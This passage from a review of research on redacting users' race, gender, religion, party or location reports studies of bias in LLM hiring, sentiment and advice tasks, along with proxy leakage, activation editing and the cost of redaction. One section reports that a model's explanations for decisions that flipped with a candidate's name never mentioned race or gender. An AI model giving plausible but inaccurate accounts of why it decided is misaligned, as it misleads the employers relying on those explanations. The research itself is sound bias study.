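In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared the two approaches on a different task. They gave small models census records and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one condition they deleted the person's race, and in another they told the model to ignore it. They measured bias as the difference between Black and White people in how often the model predicted a high income.

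For two ordinary Gemma models given a few worked examples, this difference was smaller with deletion than with the instruction in all four comparisons. For example, with four examples, Gemma 3 1B had a difference of 3 percentage points after deletion and 8 points with the instruction. But the models were right only 52 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

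In that paper, Tenorio and colleagues mainly studied differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single record. They found that it weakened stereotypes when models scored sentences but did not reliably make the models' outputs fairer.

Redaction has an advantage when a message states the attribute outright, because it removes the attribute instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. An instruction to ignore the attribute could have an advantage when the attribute is only implied, because it also applies to cues that a detection program would miss. That advantage is mostly theoretical so far. Using real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that telling models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

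### Adapting the style without changing the content

Some users would want an answer to reflect who they are, but redaction alone gives everyone the same answer. Zhang and colleagues' optional last step is meant to preserve useful personalization. They tested it by having models adapt answers for a high-school student and for someone with a PhD, then comparing the reading levels of the two versions using a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

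When the researchers simply asked a model to adapt its style, the reading levels moved further apart, but PB rose on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA. Asking for a simpler explanation also changed how often the answer was right. When the model first answered the redacted question and then changed only the presentation, the reading levels still differed considerably and PB stayed low.

The model determines the content of its answer before it receives any information about the user, so the user's identity can affect only the wording. Adapting the wording to a user's education is easy to justify, since readers plausibly need different levels of explanation. It is less clear what style would suit a Muslim or a Republican, and trying to provide one could itself rely on stereotypes. Reading level was chosen partly to avoid that problem.

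### Redacted CVs and student work

In hiring and grading, the details describe the person the model is judging. Redacting details about the author reduced bias but did not eliminate it in an early grading study at the 2024 OzCHI, an Australian conference on human–computer interaction.

*Revealing Hidden Bias in AI* (Beatty, Masanthia and colleagues, 2024) tested redaction on CVs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B wrote 960 reports that described job candidates' strengths and weaknesses and suggested interview questions. The researchers compared reports based on the original CVs with reports based on versions in which Claude had removed or masked personal details, including specific locations.

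They then had Claude score each section of the reports for eight kinds of bias, including religious and political bias, from 0 (none) to 2 (clear). The total score was 27.9 per cent lower for the redacted CVs. Two other bias detectors, which worked sentence by sentence, found 0.3 and 2.3 per cent more bias after redaction.

What Claude counted as bias probably explains much of the disagreement. One passage it marked as clear gender bias begins "She demonstrates significant experience in data analysis" and goes on to praise the candidate. A model will rarely write "she" without information about the candidate's gender, so redaction was almost bound to reduce this score. In the reports Claude itself wrote, gender bias fell from 206 to 28 on this measure, but that drop doesn't show that women received fairer assessments.

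The study provides almost no evidence on politics or religion. Claude found very few instances of either bias in the original reports, so there was little for redaction to reduce, although Beatty and colleagues describe these biases as more resistant to it. Location was redacted too, but it was not one of the eight categories. A more informative study would have compared the models' hiring recommendations for equally qualified candidates before and after redaction.

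In a larger study, *PBa-LLM*, Mancera, Morales and colleagues (2025) used six anonymisation programs to remove sensitive information, such as identities and geographic locations, from 24,000 candidate profiles. They then trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the anonymised profiles to score CVs. The models scored CVs about as well as they did without anonymisation, which suggests that a CV screener doesn't need much of this information.

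To reduce gender bias, Mancera and colleagues added another existing method to the anonymisation. Their main result therefore concerns privacy and performance, and should not count as evidence that anonymisation alone makes scoring fair.

### Replacing politicians' names

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test on politics, though it concerns politicians rather than users. It tested whether changing the politician named in a sentence changes how a model classifies the sentiment towards that person. In the paper's example, a sentence says that someone had limited means but helped to solve a conflict, and the model should give the same classification whoever is named.

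They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports, in six languages, and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person named. To measure how much the answers changed with the name, they used this formula:

IC = (1/m) Σ H(Y_i)

IC stands for inconsistency, m is the number of sentences and Y_i is the set of labels that sentence i received with different names. H is entropy, which measures how mixed the labels are. If a sentence gets the same label with every name, its entropy is 0. If it gets a positive label with half the names and a neutral label with the other half, its entropy is 1 bit.

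All the models were inconsistent in every language. On average, they rated the same sentences more favourably when the name belonged to a politician of the left, centre-left or centre than when it belonged to one of the right or far right. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones from the same family.

The researchers then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. This form of redaction substitutes a false value that keeps some attributes and removes the political ones. The models became more consistent and slightly more accurate, and the differences between political groups largely disappeared.

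A small political difference remained because the researchers had deliberately chosen new names that preserved gender and origin. The models rated women's names slightly higher than men's (0.03 above average compared with 0.01 below), and women were overrepresented among the left-wing politicians. The models also rated Russian and other non-Western names lower, and many of these had replaced the names of far-left or far-right politicians.

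Elbouanani and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that political associations were the main source of the bias. But a famous politician's name is also associated with their record, scandals and press coverage, and replacing the name removed all of these along with the party. A further test could keep the invented names and add a party label to each. If the bias returned, the label alone would be enough to cause it.

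Replacing names would still be practical for some uses. A company that analyses the tone of news coverage could swap in invented names, collect the model's labels and then match them to the real politicians. This would be harder with sentences that depend on who the person is, and the researchers excluded those that a name change would make false.

### Removing the user's location or party

The experiment by Col and Chan also serves as a test of redacting location. Deleting the user's country from prompts unrelated to geography almost completely stopped Llama 3.1 8B from mentioning the country, and worked much better than replacing it with "Unknown".

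Redaction also worked better than fine-tuning. Col and Chan fine-tuned two models on varied, neutral answers to try to stop them from mentioning the user's country for no reason. This made almost no difference to Llama and made the problem worse in Qwen3-8B.

However, a program only searched the answers for the country's name and closely related words, so it would have missed regional slang or a stereotype that didn't name the place. The experiment shows that deleting the location stops one of its visible effects, but not that it makes the advice equally good for people in different places.

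No published study appears to have removed a user's stated party and measured political bias again, or removed a user's location and measured the fairness of advice again. There are effects on which redaction could be tested. For example, *Poli-Bias*, a 2026 study of international conflicts, found that two Qwen3.5 models shifted significantly towards the aggressor when the user identified with that country.

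The result of such a test would be easy to predict for artificial prompts. Deleting "I am a Republican" from one of Cen and colleagues' prompts leaves the same election question that they also asked without any identity, so the answer should return to the model's default. Real messages are much harder, because someone who mentions voting Republican may also write about gun rights, a church and a small town in Oklahoma. Deleting the party's name would leave all of those details in the model's input.

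## Tests of what models can still infer after redaction

Deleting a stated attribute leaves its proxies in place. An employer might remove "Muslim" from a CV but keep a line about volunteering at Friday prayers. Leakage tests measure how well a model, a simple classifier or a person can infer the deleted attribute from such proxies. Most of these tests cover ethnicity and gender, so they provide limited evidence about politics, religion and location.

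### How a proxy reveals a group

Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of job applicants. A marker, such as a particular language, appears in 60 per cent of the group's CVs and in 2 per cent of everyone else's. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 belong to the group, and 60 of them list the marker. Of the other 900, 18 list it. An applicant with the marker therefore has a 60 in 78 chance of belonging to the group, or about 77 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

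P(group | marker) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.77

Removing the applicant's name does not change this calculation. The result depends on the size of the group, and if the group made up only 1 per cent of applicants, the same marker would raise the probability to about 23 per cent.

The marker is missing from the CVs of 40 group members, so a model relying on it would give each of them only a 4 per cent chance of belonging to the group. The model would also wrongly place 18 outsiders in the group.

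Several weak markers can reveal as much as one strong one. A marker that is three times as common inside the group as outside it triples the odds of membership. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, three such markers raise them to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 per cent. This assumes that the markers are independent within each group, but real hobbies and activities overlap, so three of them would usually reveal somewhat less. Even so, a redactor who deletes the language and leaves the hobbies may not have removed much of the evidence of membership.

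### CVs without names in Singapore

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested such markers on 4,100 CVs with no names. They started from 100 real job advertisements in Singapore and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a plain CV for each. They made 40 more versions of every CV by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each of these suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one gender. One version for a Malay man listed the Malay language, the martial art silat, crowd control at Friday prayers and gym workouts. Qualifications and work experience were the same in all 41 versions of a CV.

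When asked to guess the candidates' ethnicity and gender, the models were nearly always right. Their macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the groups, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore did just as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

The researchers then removed one kind of marker at a time. These are the scores for Gemini 3 Flash:

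| Markers left in the CV | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The model could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but they gave it no information about gender, which it inferred from the other three kinds of marker. An ethnicity score of 0.130 is close to the 0.1 that a model would get by putting every candidate in the same group.

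Tan and colleagues conclude that language dominates the inference of ethnicity, but their test shows only that language is enough to infer it. They always removed languages last, so the score of 0.130 comes from CVs with no markers at all. An employer is more likely to delete the languages and overlook a mention of a mosque. The experiment didn't test such CVs, and a model would probably still recognise many of the Malay candidates from them.

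The scores are also high by design. The researchers took the markers from "common (and reductive) sociocultural stereotypes" and told the models in the prompt to guess from stereotypes. Many real Malay applicants list neither silat nor a mosque. The results show how much a model can infer from strong cues, and Tan and colleagues warn against reading the hiring gaps as rates of real discrimination.

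### Hiring decisions and religious markers

A model that can guess a candidate's ethnicity may not act on it, so the researchers also had 18 models make hiring decisions in two ways. In the first, a model compared a CV containing markers with the plain CV for the same job and picked the better candidate or declared a tie. Ties counted as half a win, so a model that ignored the markers would give every group a win rate of 0.5. The table shows the average win rates.

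| Type of occupation | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Mostly female | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Balanced | 0.648 | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.580 |

Every group's CVs did better than the plain CV, so the models generally favored candidates who listed some languages and interests, but the advantage was larger for Chinese candidates. When the researchers split the four ethnic groups by gender, the gap between the best and worst of the eight resulting groups averaged 6.5 percentage points.

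In the second setting, the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often a CV from each group got the highest score for its job. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was similar, at 6.3 points. Chinese men ranked highest in both settings. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the direct comparisons, and Malay women in the scoring.

Changes to the prompt did little to reduce the gap. Asking for a short explanation raised the average gap to 7.2 points in both settings, although it narrowed the gap for some models. Telling four of the models that identical candidates should receive identical scores reduced their average gap only from 6.7 to 6.1 points.

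Many of the markers are religious. Some Malay versions of the CV mention directing traffic at a mosque or helping with its weekend classes for women. Some Indian versions mention cooking for food drives at a temple or managing crowds at Thaipusam, a Hindu festival. The Chinese and Caucasian versions contain nothing religious. The two groups with religious markers were also the two that generally ranked lowest, so part of what looks like ethnic bias could be a reaction to religion. The researchers didn't separate the effects of ethnicity and religion or ask the models to guess anyone's religion. A simple test would be to replace the mosque with a church and leave the rest of the CV unchanged.

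Religion can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remained when the researchers removed everything except the languages. In this smaller test, the Chinese versions, which listed Mandarin, won most often with all four models. The gap between the best and worst language groups ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini.

None of the advertisements required Mandarin, but about three-quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, and an employer there could reasonably see it as useful for dealing with customers. A model might therefore favour Mandarin speakers without inferring anyone's ethnicity, and the gap between groups would be the same as if it had.

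### CVs redacted after a model has written them

Many applicants now use chatbots to write their CVs, which creates another way for redacted information to leak. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model is given the applicant's name to write a CV and somebody removes the name afterwards.

The researchers took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and combined each with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Each model wrote 1,200 CVs in German, one for every combination. Since every profile appeared with every name, any consistent difference between the men's and women's CVs had to come from the names.

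The researchers then redacted the CVs more carefully than most employers would. They deleted the personal details and any other mention of the name, and neutralised gendered job titles. For example, "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater", and both "Kaufmann" (salesman) and "Kauffrau" (saleswoman) became "Kauf-mann/-frau". Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict the gender or ethnicity of the original name from the remaining words. They tested it on CVs from profiles it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

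| Model that wrote the CVs | Gender predicted correctly | Ethnicity predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The word that revealed gender most was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral term for a skilled worker or specialist. All three models used it more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini preferred "Fachmann" and Gemini often wrote "Profi". The redaction replaced "Fachmann" and its female equivalent, "Fachfrau", with the same neutral form. This didn't hide gender, because the models tended to use "Fachkraft" for women instead, and a redactor looking for gendered words would have no reason to change it.

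The classifier found ethnicity nearly impossible to predict. A few CVs gave Turkish as the applicant's mother tongue, which the models must have inferred from the name, but this was too rare to help the classifier much. Turkish names apparently had little effect on how the models worded the rest of the CV.

The researchers removed the names only after the models had already used them. If the models had never received the names, the men's and women's CVs would have differed only by chance, and the classifier would have had nothing to learn. Leininger and colleagues therefore suggest that applicants leave their names out when they ask a chatbot for help. That may take some effort, since a chatbot with a memory can already have the name from an earlier conversation. Similarly, an employer who has one model summarise applications and another rank them needs to redact before the summary, because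 the summary itself may contain new cues.

Being able to predict an attribute doesn't prove discrimination, as the researchers point out. Their classifier learned the significance of "Fachkraft" from hundreds of labelled CVs. A model screening applications has no such labels and may treat "Fachkraft" and "Fachmann" as equivalent. The study didn't test hiring decisions, so the leakage it found shows only that bias could occur.

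### Bias from the name of a college

Some proxies are also qualifications, which makes them hard to redact. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested one such proxy, the name of a college. They took real CVs from people in information technology, anonymised them, and added a line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta.

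That line was enough to make the models favour candidates from the historically Black colleges, even though their prompts told them not to discriminate. Colleges also differ in prestige and specialisms, so race may not be the only reason. The best evidence that race mattered is that the gap shrank considerably when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of it.

This bias appeared when prompts included realistic details, such as the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as did the gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. When Karvonen and Marks changed only candidates' names and pronouns, adding Meta's description raised Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates from 2 to 11 points. In three commercial models, the bias persisted after they deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's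 text.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case it recommended interviewing Tamika Williams on the grounds that her technical skills would transfer from government work. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. An employer who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

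### Editing activations instead of the text

Karvonen and Marks reduced these gaps by activation editing, in four steps that they applied at every layer of the model.

1. Run the model on texts associated with two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. This gives two lists of numbers, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one list from the other and divide each number by its usual spread (the standard deviation). Rescaling the result to a length of 1 gives a direction, u, that represents the difference between the groups.
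3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose texts about one group average 6 along the direction and texts about the other average 2, which puts the midpoint at 4. Activations at 7 and 1 both move to 4, so position along the direction no longer distinguishes the candidates. The researchers did this for race and gender together.

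Tam's experiment on political party used a simpler edit, which sets the component along the direction to zero. When Karvonen and Marks tried this for race and gender, it made the Gemma 3 models stop giving valid answers. Zero may be far from the values a model normally has along that direction, whereas the midpoint is within the usual range.

The edit cut the gaps in interview rates to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked for college names, although the directions came from separate, invented scenarios that mentioned no colleges. Unlike redaction, activation editing doesn't require anyone to recognise that Morehouse is a cue, as long as the model represents the college and the name in a similar way.

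The table shows two possible drawbacks. MMLU is a general-knowledge test, and the interview rate is the share of all candidates the model recommended when the prompt contained realistic details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
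| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the four models lost little general knowledge. The change in interview rates is more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute it mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain the whole change in Gemma 3 12B. If two groups are 12 points apart and both move to a rate between their old ones, the overall average changes by at most 6 points, but this model's average rose by 13.5. The edit evidently raised interview rates for everyone, and an employer would need to check for such side effects.

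Activation editing also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer can use it on an open model but not on one offered only as an online service. The method needs example texts for each attribute, and the researchers tested only race and gender, with two groups for each. Religion has many groups and would probably need several directions. Tam's results for politics were mixed. Location poses a further difficulty because a model often needs it for one part of a task but should ignore it in another.

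### Indirect cues that redaction tools miss

Most organisations that redact text use software, and several benchmarks test how much these tools leave behind. For *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write medical consultations, chatbot conversations and meeting transcripts about fictional people. They based these people on US census records so they could estimate how many Americans shared each combination of details. The details included state of residence, race and citizenship, but not religion or politics.

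Researchers redacted texts with 12 tools and asked GPT-4.1 to infer the missing details. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to give a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

| How the text conveyed the details | Re-identified with no redaction | Average after redaction | Best tool |
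|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 100% | 44% | 22% |
| Stated in an unusual form | 98% | 69% | 33% |
| Only implied (no direct identifiers) | 32% | 28% | 19% |

Most of the tools hid fewer than 10 per cent of the implied details that GPT-4.1 could infer from the original text. For example, when GPT-4.1 was prompted to remove personal information, it left in a school trip to the "Tech Museum in San Jose", which suggests that the speaker lives in California. Tools also sometimes failed to remove details that were stated plainly. One tool, GLiNER, masked the sentence in which a speaker said they lived in Montana but left in a remark about Montana winters.

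These percentages probably understate the risk of bias. A model that infers only that someone lives in California has not re-identified them by the benchmark's standard, because millions of other people live there, but the inference could still bias its output.

How well a redaction tool works depends heavily on its instructions. Krčo and colleagues tested an iterative method in which one model tries to infer personal details and another rewrites the text to prevent it. When the method had a full list of the details to hide, it cut re-identification to 2 per cent for plainly stated details and 18 per cent for implied ones. When the list included only five of the 15 kinds of detail, chosen at random, the figures were 44 and 22 per cent. Naming religion and politics explicitly should therefore make redacting them more effective. Another prompt in the benchmark lists "religious or political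 group" among the things to remove, but the texts contained neither, so the benchmark did not test how well it removes them.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used a commercial Microsoft Azure tool to redact patient descriptions taken from medical exam questions. They searched for each patient's record using three known facts about the patient, and found that 74 per cent of the original information was still available. However, much of that information consists of symptoms and test results, which a redactor would want to keep so that a doctor or model could make a diagnosis. The figure is a reason to worry about privacy, but it doesn't measure how often the tool fails to hide someone's religion or location.

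*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests what weak cues reveal in combination. Most of the cues in its 5,000 messages reveal little alone. In one example, a guest asks a host for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and a list of the carbohydrates in each meal. Together, these requests suggest diabetes. A detector has to find the complete set of cues, name the attribute they reveal and flag it only if the sender wants to hide it. The benchmark covers eight attributes, including nationality and health but not religion, politics or location.

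All seven existing privacy detectors scored below 10 out of 100. Microsoft's Presidio, which is built to find names and phone numbers, scored zero. The detector from Ponomarenko and colleagues' CAPID project uses a language model to find personal details in context, but it scored only 3.9 and caught about 27 per cent of the cues. The best general-purpose model small enough to run on an ordinary computer scored 24.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.4.

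Four human reviewers working alone did no better than the small models, scoring 23.0 on a sample of 200 messages. With suggestions from Claude Opus 5 they scored 53.7, still below Claude's own score of 60.1, because they rarely found anything Claude had missed. An employee checking each CV by eye would therefore probably miss many combinations of cues, though the test messages were written to be difficult.

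Training helped far more. A small Qwen model's score rose from 7.7 to 79.8 after training on 3,500 of the messages. However, the test messages came from the same artificial source, and real text may be harder. The researchers searched 700 human-written documents for similar sets of cues, but only 20 sets passed their checks, partly because the researchers seldom had reliable information about the writers.

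The benchmark focuses on small models for privacy reasons, since a user who sends a message to an online service for redaction has already disclosed it. But an employer trying to prevent bias already holds the CVs. If data protection rules allow it, the employer could use the most capable model available to redact them, then give only the redacted versions to the model that ranks the candidates.

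## Tests of what redaction costs the answer

Redaction can make a model's answer worse, because some requests depend on the details it removes. Estimates of this loss in quality differ widely. In one experiment, a judge preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt about three-quarters of the time. In another, GPT-5 could still answer adequately without 86 per cent of the personal details in users' messages.

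### Requests that depend on the attribute

In each of these three requests, the attribute determines the right answer.

| Original | Full redaction | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| I live in Dundee with two small children and get Universal Credit. What else can I claim? | I live in CITY with two small children and get Universal Credit. What else can I claim? | I live in Scotland with two small children and get Universal Credit. What else can I claim? |
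| I'm a Jain and my doctor wants me to eat more protein. What should I cook? | I'm RELIGION and my doctor wants me to eat more protein. What should I cook? | I'm religious and my doctor wants me to eat more protein. What should I cook? |
| I'm a registered Republican in New York. Can I vote in the Democratic primary? | I'm a registered PARTY in STATE. Can I vote in the PARTY primary? | I'm registered with a major party in the United States. Can I vote in another party's primary? |

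Full redaction could make the first answer wrong in a way the parent would have no reason to suspect. Universal Credit is a British benefit, so the model would probably answer for Britain as a whole and might leave out the Scottish Child Payment, which only families in Scotland can get.

The other two answers would probably be vague. A model given "I'm RELIGION" can list high-protein foods and warn about religious restrictions, but the list may well include chicken and eggs, which Jains don't eat. The answer about the primary can only be that some states restrict a party's primary to its registered members and others don't. Using the same placeholder for both parties also hides that the voter belongs to a different party from the one holding the primary.

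Generalisation works best for location, because places come in nested levels. "Scotland" is specific enough for the benefits question, but "the United Kingdom" is not. Rules for primaries vary by state, so any region larger than a state is too broad. Religion has no useful broader category here. The Jain could instead write "I don't eat meat, fish, eggs or root vegetables", which gives the model the relevant dietary restrictions, but that list is a strong proxy for the religion.

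### How judges rate the answers

In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of protecting private information in prompts, including redaction with numbered placeholders. To measure how much redaction worsened the answers, they had Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model, answer the original and redacted versions of the same prompts. A judge model then chose the better answer in each pair.

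When Qwen was also the judge, it preferred the answer to the original prompt for 78 per cent of 50 prompts containing personal details and 80 per cent of 50 prompts containing passwords and other secrets. Llama 3.2 3B judged 20 of the prompts with personal details, preferring the answer to the original for 75 per cent and the answer to the redacted version for 20 per cent. With only 20 prompts, the true rate of preference for the original could plausibly be from about 53 to 89 per cent.

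Agyemang and colleagues call this loss of quality modest, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much worse an answer is. If redaction made every answer slightly less specific, a careful judge might prefer the original answer every time. The prompts were also artificial documents full of names, addresses and phone numbers, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of removing someone's religion or party.

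Some requests can't be redacted without losing their meaning. The researchers wrote prompts that identified people only by their circumstances, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. A judge model could still identify the person or organisation in 19 of 20 prompts after redaction, the same number as before, and in all 20 when another model had also rephrased them. The prompts were about the same relationships that identified the person. Someone asking how to tell devout parents about leaving their church has the same problem.

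Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *PII-Bench*, estimated how much worse a model's answers become when personal details are masked. GPT-4o answered questions about 200 descriptions of people, and the researchers scored how well each answer matched the one based on the full description, which scored 1 by definition. The score combined similarity in meaning with a model's rating of quality. Masking every personal detail reduced the score to 0.52. Masking only the details irrelevant to the question reduced it to 0.89, and still hid 83 per cent of the details.

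Most of the loss therefore came from hiding details needed to answer the question. For example, if a user asks whether a candidate would suit a senior research post, the model needs the candidate's education and work history but not their phone number.

Ponomarenko and colleagues also found an advantage for selective redaction in a test on 150 Reddit posts. They compared answers based on fully masked posts with answers based on posts in which their program had masked only the details it classified as irrelevant. As judges, GPT-4 chose the answer based on the selectively masked post 80 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 79 per cent. However, the test favoured answers that used personal details, because the researchers told the answering model to use the information provided "as much as possible" and showed the judge the unmasked post.

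### The least information a model needs

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the smallest amount of personal information that each of nine models needed to give an acceptable answer.

1. Remove each detail on its own, then try generalising it on its own. If the answer fails both times, keep the detail.
2. Remove all the other details, or generalise those that the model couldn't do without in step 1, and check the answer.
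3. If it fails, relax the protection of one detail by one step, from removed to generalised or from generalised to original. Check the more private versions first.
4. Stop at the first version whose answer passes.

The researchers used 315 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, each with at least three kinds of personal detail. A program put the original details back into each answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer still covered all the key points. The table shows what happened to the details for four of the models.

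| Model | Removed | Generalised | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

The more capable models generally needed less. The smallest one, with half a billion parameters, needed most of the details in their original form.

Places were harder to remove than names. With GPT-5, 430 of the 564 places mentioned (76 per cent) could be removed, compared with 297 of 324 names (92 per cent). Another 82 places could be generalised, and the remaining 52 had to be kept in full. Generalising protected privacy less than removal did. Two other models recovered 6 to 15 per cent of the generalised details from the text and 3 to 8 per cent of the removed ones, depending on the source of the prompts.

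The messages contained only two mentions of religion, far too few to support a conclusion. Both could be removed for GPT-5 but had to be kept in full for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results don't list political affiliation as a category.

The search probably understates how much redaction worsens answers. GPT-4o judged each answer to a message only once, and the search stopped at the first version that passed. Each additional version tried gave GPT-4o another chance to pass a poor answer by mistake.

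The results for medical exam questions are also suspiciously good. Zhou and colleagues used only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times in a row from the full text. GPT-5 could still answer them correctly five times in a row after the program had removed 709 of the 743 pieces of health information. A question without its symptoms should be very hard, so the model may have remembered the questions from its training or inferred the answers from the options. The researchers say future work should account for this kind of contamination.

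### Why some studies find little loss

In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) found that redaction caused almost no loss in performance. They trained three older language models to read a description of a case and predict whether a country had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Each description contained an average of 86 names, dates, places and organisations. The best model scored 0.86 on the original texts and between 0.84 and 0.86 on the redacted ones, depending on what replaced the details. The largest drop for any model was 0.03.

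Zhang and colleagues likewise found that selective redaction barely affected Llama 3.3's accuracy.

The kind of task explains much of the difference between studies. An applicant's name doesn't affect whether a country violated the convention, and a user's religion doesn't affect the answer to a general-knowledge question. In other tasks the model only has to copy the detail. If a user asks for a letter to a landlord in Leeds, the model can write "CITY" and a program can restore the name afterwards. But if the user asks for advice about benefits in Leeds, the model needs the place to work out what to write, so restoring the name would only make a generic answer look local.

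How much redaction worsens an answer also depends on the model. Agyemang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the answers, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that missing details harm the answers of small models more. GPT-5 would probably have lost fewer of the comparisons.

The form of redaction also affects how much it harms the answer. Zhou and colleagues left in whatever turned out to be necessary for each model, while Agyemang and colleagues masked everything their program detected. Saha and colleagues found that replacing words with labels such as "PERSON" generally harmed predictions least in the human rights cases, which is plausible because a label preserves the role of the missing word.

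Finally, the studies used different standards for success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an answer passed if it covered the key points, so the judge would have missed a small loss of quality. In Agyemang and colleagues' study, the judge had to choose the better of two answers, so a slightly worse redacted answer could lose even if it covered the key points.

### Judging which details are relevant

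Selective redaction works only if the redactor can tell which details are relevant, because removing a relevant detail makes the answer worse and keeping an irrelevant one could bias it.

Zhang and colleagues' system made both kinds of error, but only about six in 500 queries (98.8 per cent agreement with human judgement). The task was fairly easy, however, because each question came with a single identity that was usually irrelevant. A program that deleted every identity would probably have scored well too.

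The task in PII-Bench was much harder. Its descriptions of one person contained about eight personal details on average, and a typical question needed two of them. Twenty-five graduate students with experience in privacy research had an F1 score of 0.95 at picking the relevant details. GPT-4o scored 0.63 with a simple prompt and 0.72 with the best prompting method. It scored 0.84 when given a list of the details to choose from, so part of the difficulty was finding and copying out the right words.

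GPT-4o did worse on 200 particularly long or dense cases, where its best score without a list was 0.46 and people scored 0.90. Small models did poorly even on the ordinary descriptions, which is a problem for people who want to redact on their own computers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.33 with the simple prompt. Shen and colleagues presented the benchmark at ACL in July 2026, but these scores come from early 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

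Training can help small models. In CAPID, Ponomarenko and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to find personal details and judge their relevance. On their own artificial test questions, it correctly judged the relevance of 93 per cent of the details it found, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini.

Accuracy was lower on real text. On the Reddit posts, the trained model correctly recognised about 80 per cent of the relevant details and 68 per cent of the irrelevant ones. It would therefore remove about one in five of the details needed for the answer and keep about one in three of the unneeded ones. GPT-4.1 mini did worse on both, at 69 and 59 per cent. The researchers list results for location and other types of detail in these posts, but not for belief.

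Models can also misjudge which details they need. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 to decide which details to remove, generalise or keep in messages from WildChat. It chose to remove only 20 of the 237 places, although the search had found that it could do without 205. It generalised 136 and kept 81 in full. Keeping this much detail protects the quality of the answer but leaves in many cues that could bias it. With multiple-choice legal questions, by contrast, GPT-5 chose to remove 87 per cent of all the details.

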